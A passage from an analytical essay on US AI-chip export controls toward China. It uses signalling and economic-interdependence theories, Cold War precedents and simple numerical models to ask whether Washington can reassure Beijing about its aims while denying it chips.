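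Suppose that building a domestic supply costs C, that losing foreign chips without one would cost L, and that Beijing puts the chance of losing them at d. The investment is worth making when

d × L > C

The formula contains no term for American motives. Beijing would spend the same amount whether it put d at 90% because it thinks America is greedy, because it thinks America is permanently frightened, or because Congress keeps overruling the president. A war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, could also cut off supplies without any American decision.

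The fund's timing doesn't separate a belief about intent from other explanations either. China set up the fund in 2014, four years before the restrictions on ZTE and eight before the chip controls. The fund's growth since then suggests that d has risen, which the controls would explain. Chip factories have also become more expensive, so a larger fund doesn't necessarily mean a proportionally larger effort.

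China's treatment of the H20 and H200 is more revealing because doubt about supply alone would have led to a different policy. Buyers who expect to lose access to a product stock up while they can, as Chinese companies did when they bought billions of dollars' worth of H20 chips in the months before the April 2025 licence requirement. If Beijing had worried only about interruption, it should have let them buy as many H200s as they could while paying for domestic chips as well. Its reluctance suggests a further motive, which could be a fear of backdoors or a wish to guarantee sales for domestic chipmakers. A fear of backdoors is partly a belief about American intent, but the wish to protect a young industry is not, and it may be enough to explain the policy.

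Other behaviour would better show which of the two beliefs China holds. If Beijing thought the United States was frightened, it would have reason to offer proof that chips were staying in civilian hands. That offer would achieve nothing if the United States was greedy, and little if it was unreliable because of its own politics. Researchers could also look at whether China prepares for dangers beyond lost supplies. Stockpiling chips is a response to doubt about trade, while moving data centres out of reach of American missiles would be a response to doubt about American aims. Even such a move might only be preparation for the worst, which offensive realists expect of any great power.

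### Copeland's rival explanation

Relations could worsen after denial even if Beijing learned nothing from it about American motives. The American political scientist Dale Copeland explained how in a 1996 article, *Economic Interdependence and War*, and later in a book with the same title. He argued that trade can keep the peace, as liberals had claimed, when a state that depends on it expects it to continue, because both sides gain. When that state expects to be cut off, it may fight to escape its dependence, as realists had warned. Japan's decision to go to war after the American oil embargo of 1941 fits his argument.

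A simplified version weighs what a state gains if trade stays open against what it loses if a supplier cuts it off. Let p be the chance that trade continues, B the benefit if it does, and K the cost of losing it after the state has come to rely on it. Then:

expected value of trade = p × B − (1 − p) × K

If B is 10 and K is 20, a state that is 90% confident of continued trade expects a value of 7. At 50% confidence, it expects −5. Suppose that conflict would be worth −3, because it is costly but might secure what the state needs. The state then prefers peace as long as p is above about 57%, and may turn to conflict below that. The supplier's motive doesn't enter the calculation, so if p is 50%, the danger to peace is the same whether America acts out of greed or fear.

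Self-reliance makes conflict less tempting in this model. If China halved its dependence, so that B was 5 and K was 10, it would prefer peace whenever its confidence, p, was above about 47%. Keeping China dependent on American chips, as some American officials hope to do, would therefore raise the stakes of any later cutoff.

Beliefs about intent can still matter in Copeland's theory because they can affect p. Suppose Beijing thinks a greedy America would cut off trade 80% of the time and a security-seeking one 40% of the time. If Beijing raises its estimate of the probability that America is greedy from 30% to 60%, the chance it assigns to a cutoff rises from 52% to 64%. In this example, Beijing already expected most of that risk before it changed its view of American aims.

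The polls fit Copeland's theory somewhat better than a theory about types, because Chinese respondents put trade well ahead of most other issues in the relationship with the United States. Sun's account, in which Chinese policymakers came to expect lasting pressure and prepared to endure it, also fits Copeland's theory somewhat better. But the public might care about trade for its own sake and judge American aims by something else, such as Taiwan.

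Chips give a country less reason to use force than oil does, which weakens the theory's most alarming prediction. An army can seize an oilfield and pump from it, but a captured chip factory would soon stop working without foreign machines, parts and engineers. A war over Taiwan would therefore be a poor way for China to get chips. If China expected to lose access, though, it might still become more willing to use force because it would have less trade left to lose.

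Signaling theory and Copeland's theory imply different ways to improve relations. If Beijing is mainly suspicious of American aims, evidence that Washington is acting only out of fear should improve relations even if it sells no more chips. If Beijing mainly doubts its future access to chips, that evidence would do little, and a dependable supply would help more, even from a government Beijing distrusted. China's response to the H200 offer fits both explanations equally well. The offer gave China access without any reassurance about American aims, and China mostly declined it, which could reflect suspicion of a trap. But Washington had blocked the H20 and released it again within a few months, so Beijing also had little reason to think the new supply would last.

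## Whether reassurance can work alongside denial

Washington might keep the chip controls and use some other action to show Beijing that it isn't greedy. The United States and the Soviet Union came to trust each other much more in the late 1980s, while CoCom, which lasted until 1994, kept restricting technology sales to the Soviet bloc. This is only a partial precedent, because the Soviet Union did most of the reassuring and was also the side being denied technology.

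### What Gorbachev gave up

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, is the main example in Kydd's work on reassurance. In his 2005 book, Kydd describes the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed in December 1987, as the first important costly signal from Moscow.

Under the treaty, the two countries scrapped all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Brookings (2016) puts the total at 2,692, most of them Soviet. Moscow also made concessions to get the treaty. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that in February 1987 it stopped insisting on a single package that also covered strategic weapons and missile defence. It then agreed to destroy its newly deployed SS-23 missiles, and during the talks it proposed cutting conventional forces in Europe by 25%.

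Larger concessions followed. Gorbachev announced at the United Nations in December 1988 that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for the West to do the same. Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, and later that year he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall.

A greedy Soviet Union might have signed the INF Treaty, because it would have kept thousands of other nuclear weapons and the goodwill from signing might have weakened NATO. It would have been much less willing to withdraw the tank divisions it needed to attack Western Europe, or to give up countries it already dominated. A security-seeking Soviet Union would also have taken a risk by withdrawing, but it wouldn't have been giving up something it wanted for its own sake.

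American views of the Soviet Union changed a great deal. Reagan called it an "evil empire" in 1983, but in Red Square in May 1988 he said that he had been talking about another time. His successor, George H. W. Bush, said in 1989 that the world would be better off if Gorbachev's reforms succeeded. Forsberg (1999) argues in *Power, interests and trust* that the end of the Cold War can be told as a story of developing trust.

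### Whether decline forced his hand

The main objection is that Gorbachev had little choice. The Soviet economy was failing, and a greedy government that could no longer afford the arms race might have made the same concessions to gain time.

The objection matters because it changes the likelihood ratio. Suppose an American official in 1988 thought there was an 80% chance that the Soviet Union was greedy. Suppose also that a security-seeking Soviet Union would leave Eastern Europe with probability 0.8, and a greedy one with probability 0.1. The withdrawal then cuts the official's estimate of greed from 80% to 33%. If economic decline raises the probability that a greedy Soviet Union would leave to 0.6, the estimate falls only to 75%.

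Decline explains some of Gorbachev's actions better than others. Cutting the army and leaving Afghanistan saved money. Releasing the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in 1986 saved almost nothing, though a government that wanted Western loans might also have released him. An impoverished greedy state could have held Eastern Europe by force and cut spending elsewhere.

If weakness did force the concessions, American officials should have expected Soviet ambitions to return once the economy recovered. A comparable American concession today would be harder to attribute to weakness, because a country that leads in AI chips is under less pressure to make concessions.

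### Reforms at home

Reagan's remark in Red Square came before the troop cuts and the withdrawal from Eastern Europe, so those concessions can't explain it. The INF Treaty can explain part of it, but American officials had begun to change their minds even earlier, because of what Gorbachev was doing at home. He had relaxed censorship, legalised some private business and let more Jews emigrate. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, wrote that Sakharov's release had impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest sceptics.

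Domestic reforms can start to build trust when two rivals are too suspicious to risk an arms deal. A state that disarms suffers badly if its rival doesn't, but the results of a domestic reform depend much less on what the rival does. Suppose relaxing censorship is worth 5 to a reforming government, and the most harm a foreign rival could do by exploiting the new freedom is 1. The government gains at least 4 even if it is certain that the rival will take advantage. A government that wants a closed society would lose from the same reform, whatever the rival did.

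Unlike Kydd's first step, domestic reforms therefore don't have to be sized carefully. They can be very large, as Gorbachev's were, without exposing a security seeker to much danger from abroad. But a rival can learn about foreign policy from them only if governments that want such reforms also tend to want cooperation abroad. That link is weaker than the link between cutting an army and not planning to use it.

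The reform doesn't have to be liberal. When officers seized power in South Korea in May 1961, American officials worried that their leader, Park Chung-hee, was a secret communist, and at first withheld support. Park then cracked down on communists and began an authoritarian programme of modernisation. This evidence that he shared Washington's aims reassured the officials, and by the end of the year he was a guest at the White House.

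It is harder to say which American reforms would reassure Beijing. Welcoming Chinese students and scientists might help, since a government that saw all of China as an enemy would hesitate to do it. But a greedy government might also want their talent. Beijing may not take other liberal reforms as a sign of goodwill, because many Chinese officials regard American liberalism as a threat to their system.

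### Four kinds of cost

Quek points out that Fearon's sunk costs and tied hands differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Varying these separately gives two more kinds of signal. Installment costs come later, whatever the sender does. Reducible costs come immediately, but the sender can recover them by keeping its word.

The chip examples in this table are invented, and all of them concern assurances.

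| | Whatever the sender does later | Depending on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | Sunk: Washington gives a batch of older chips to Chinese hospitals | Reducible: Washington deposits money with a third country and gets it back if it keeps a promise to license civilian chips |
| **Paid later** | Installment: Washington signs a binding contract to pay for ten years of computing time for Chinese hospitals | Tied hands: the president publicly promises to license civilian chips, and is embarrassed only if he breaks the promise |

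Real signals often mix these costs. When the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost. They are expensive to build, but they make a later war less harmful, so a government that has built them has more reason to carry out a threat to fight.

Quek tested sunk, tied-hands, installment and reducible costs on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each read that one country had threatened to go to war over some territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. With a reducible cost, the average rating rose from 3.11 at no cost to 4.04 at the low cost and 4.95 at the high one. A low installment cost did no more for credibility than a low sunk or tied-hands cost.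 Even a high installment cost made no clear difference compared with none, perhaps because people discount future costs.

The signals in the experiment were threats, so the country got its money back by fighting. For an assurance, it would have to get the money back by keeping the peace. Participants were also told exactly what the cost was and when the country would recover it, which a real government would find hard to arrange.

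### When the prize is dominance

AI could make reassurance much harder, because it might eventually make one country far stronger than all the others. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure its rivals in that case. They worry that a rival might start a war to stop the United States from being the first to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning an ability to get its way on everything indefinitely. They don't claim that AI will provide such an advantage, and they aren't writing about export controls.

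Patell and Guest identify two problems. The power shift problem is that America's present conduct is weak evidence of how it would behave if no one could resist it, and costs that seem large today might be trivial to it by then. The type shift problem is that America's aims can change. New leaders may take over, and offensive realists make a similar point. Patell and Guest add that the power that makes America's aims dangerous may also change the aims of leaders already in office.

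In the appendices to their paper, they adapt Fearon's games as follows.

1. Chance makes America restrained or aggressive, and only America knows which.
2. America chooses how costly a signal to send.
3. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which would cost each side c.
4. If there is no war, America gains the decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. Using it is worth V to an aggressive America and nothing to a restrained one.

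Suppose c is 10 and V is 50, and the rival attacks unless it sees the signal. The table gives the results for an aggressive America.

| Signal | Doesn't send it, and war follows | Sends it, then dominates | Sends it, then keeps its word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost of 8 | −10 | 42 | −8 |
| Sunk cost of 70 | −10 | −20 | −70 |
| Deposit of 8 | −10 | 42 | 0 |
| Deposit of 70 | −10 | −20 | 0 |

An aggressive America will accept a sunk cost of 8 because this gives it time to become dominant. It would refuse a sunk cost of 70, but so would a restrained America, which gains only from avoiding war, which is worth 10 to it. In general, a restrained America will accept a sunk cost of up to c, and an aggressive one up to V + c. An aggressive America will therefore copy any sunk cost that a restrained one would accept, so the rival learns nothing from it. Installment costs fail for the same reason.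 In the earlier island game, by contrast, the committed government had more to gain from being believed.

The deposit of 70 works better because America loses it only by breaking its promise. A restrained America can make the deposit and expect to get it all back. An aggressive America will make it too, but will then find that dominating its rival isn't worth losing the deposit. Tied hands have the same effect if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least V. Patell and Guest doubt that public disapproval could be that large a penalty, since voters might not mind breaking a promise to an adversary and a dominant country could ignore foreign opinion.

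Both types of America pay the large deposit and keep their word, so the deposit reassures the rival without revealing whether America is greedy. It would separate the types only if a greedy America would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused. For instance, if a greedy America expected to lose 15 by keeping its word, because its rival would eventually catch up, it would prefer a war in which it would lose 10. It would then refuse to pay the deposit, and the refusal would reveal that it is greedy.

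Patell and Guest model changing aims separately. Let p be the chance that a restrained America becomes aggressive before it gains the advantage, and let the rival lose L if America then dominates it. The rival accepts the risk only if

p × L ≤ c

If L is 100 and c is 10, the rival will tolerate up to a 10% chance that America turns aggressive. This limit matters only when the penalty is too small to deter the later government. A deposit of 70 would deter an aggressive America that valued dominance at 50, but not one that valued it at 200.

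### Chips as a deposit

*Demonstrating Restraint* comes closest to a chip policy in its plan for making such a deposit, in which the United States would keep a large number of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy the chips. With a deposit of money, the United States could wait for the refund and then attack, but it could leave the chips in place indefinitely because it could still use them.

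Patell and Guest acknowledge serious difficulties with the plan. Congress might not accept a deposit large enough to deter an aggressive America, and AI might make America so rich that it no longer cared about the loss. A dominant America might also take the chips back by force, although it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. If Washington were also denying chips to China, it would insist that the host destroy the forfeited chips rather than pass them on.

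Another approach is to make domination impossible, for example with AI systems that refuse to help design certain weapons, or with weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. No one yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably. Beijing would also have to be sure that America had no secret systems without these limits, and inspections thorough enough to confirm this might expose secrets that the chip controls are meant to protect.

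Less ambitious measures include appointing officials with a record of restraint and requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. Patell and Guest think several of these together might be enough, though each is weak alone. They also warn that some changes, such as new rules for AI weapons, might lead rivals to think America expects to have such weapons soon.

### How much reassurance is enough

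The games assume that the United States will certainly gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think real rivals will be less sure. Beijing may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy China's independence. It may also expect to catch up later, in which case American restraint would have to last only until then.

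Suppose Beijing sees a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then gain it, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it against China. The chance of all three is 15%. With the same costs as before, Beijing would fight at anything above 10%. If reassurance lowers the last estimate from 50% to 30%, the combined chance falls to 9% and Beijing does not fight, even though it still has serious doubts about American aims.

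Chip controls work against this kind of reassurance because their purpose is to keep the United States ahead. If the controls convinced Beijing that America's chance of gaining the advantage was 70%, the danger would rise from 9% to 12.6%. To prevent a war, Washington would then have to lower Beijing's estimate of the probability of American aggression to about 24%. The controls would also delay China's recovery from a disadvantage, so American restraint would have to last longer. Washington can still reassure Beijing while denying it chips, but it would have to do more than if it sold them.

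Preventing a war is also a modest aim. Beijing could decide not to attack and still be too suspicious to limit its own weapons or AI programmes.

### Whether anyone punishes a broken assurance

Promises bind a government only if someone punishes it for breaking them. In *Backing Out or Backing In*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) asked Americans about a president who "backs out" of a threat and one who "backs into" a conflict after promising to stay out. Both presidents lost support, but the one who dropped a threat lost more.

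*International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei, 2025) reports that Quek used a similar design in 2017 and also found that people punished a leader who broke a commitment to peace. However, Takei and a colleague failed to find the effect when they repeated the experiment by Levy and colleagues in 2023. Domestic punishment for broken assurances may therefore depend on the time and circumstances. None of these experiments concerned a promise to sell technology to a rival.

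Foreigners may stop believing a country that departs from an earlier commitment. Takei tested this in May 2024 with 1,515 American adults, who read about a future in which either China or Japan announced a massive military build-up. Takei told half of them that the build-up could be seen as a departure from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. All the participants then rated how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments.

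| Country building up | Fall in credibility on a 4-point scale | Fall in the share likely to believe it |
|---|---|---|
| China | 0.40 | 18 percentage points |
| Japan | 0.16 | 5 percentage points (not statistically significant) |

Breaking a commitment damaged a rival's credibility more than an ally's. If Chinese observers react the same way, the United States loses more credibility in Beijing than in Tokyo when it breaks a promise. If Beijing counts the November 2026 rule as a broken promise, it will trust the next American promise less.

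Losing credibility may still do a government too little harm to keep it honest. Respondents were no less willing to work with the Chinese or Japanese government after hearing about the broken commitment. On other measures, such as trust in the government, Takei found evidence of punishment in only three of eight comparisons, and China fared no worse than Japan.

Audience costs may also work worst where Washington would most need them. *Audience Costs, Information, and Credible Commitment Problems* finds that they make conflict less likely only when commitment isn't the main problem. A commitment problem arises when everyone can see that a state, however sincere today, will later have a reason to break its promise, as when a country making a promise expects to become far stronger.

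### Denying now and sharing later

An American government could keep denying China chips while promising it a share of AI's benefits later. A security-seeking United States might mean this, believing that the next few years are too dangerous for sales and that afterwards it would have so much to share that China would be better off too. But a greedy United States would make the same promise to keep China quiet while it pulled ahead. The United States would also have to honor the promise when it was strongest and probably under different leaders.

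An American promise to share some of AI's benefits could be credible without revealing much about American aims. If AI made new medicines very cheap, even a greedy America might give them to China, since doing so would cost little and leave its lead intact. Beijing could reasonably expect to get the medicines and still fear domination. It could learn about American aims only if Washington gave up something that a greedy government needs.

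Washington could take several steps now to support the promise.

| Step | Would a greedy America copy it? |
|---|---|
| Promise in a speech to share later | Yes, because it costs nothing |
| Give Chinese hospitals free use of American medical AI | Probably, because it keeps control of the service and can end it |
| Pass a law stating what would end the controls | Less readily, because it would have to sell the chips or change the law if China complied |
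| Place a large share of its own chips where another country could disable them | Only if it expected to get them back or no longer need them |

If the United States started sharing now, Beijing would have something to check. For example, it could give Chinese civilian users a fixed fraction of the computing power in a data centre in a third country, and the amount would grow as American computing grew. China would get no chips, and the operator could watch for military work. The remote-access rule makes such centres harder to run, but officials could still license one.

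A greedy America might offer the same arrangement if it could still cut China off when computing mattered most, so years of reliable service would reveal little about what it would do then. Cutting China off would be less attractive if the United States had to forfeit a large deposit for ending access without good reason. But someone would have to decide what counted as a good reason, and Washington would be reluctant to let an outsider rule on whether a Chinese customer was working for the military.
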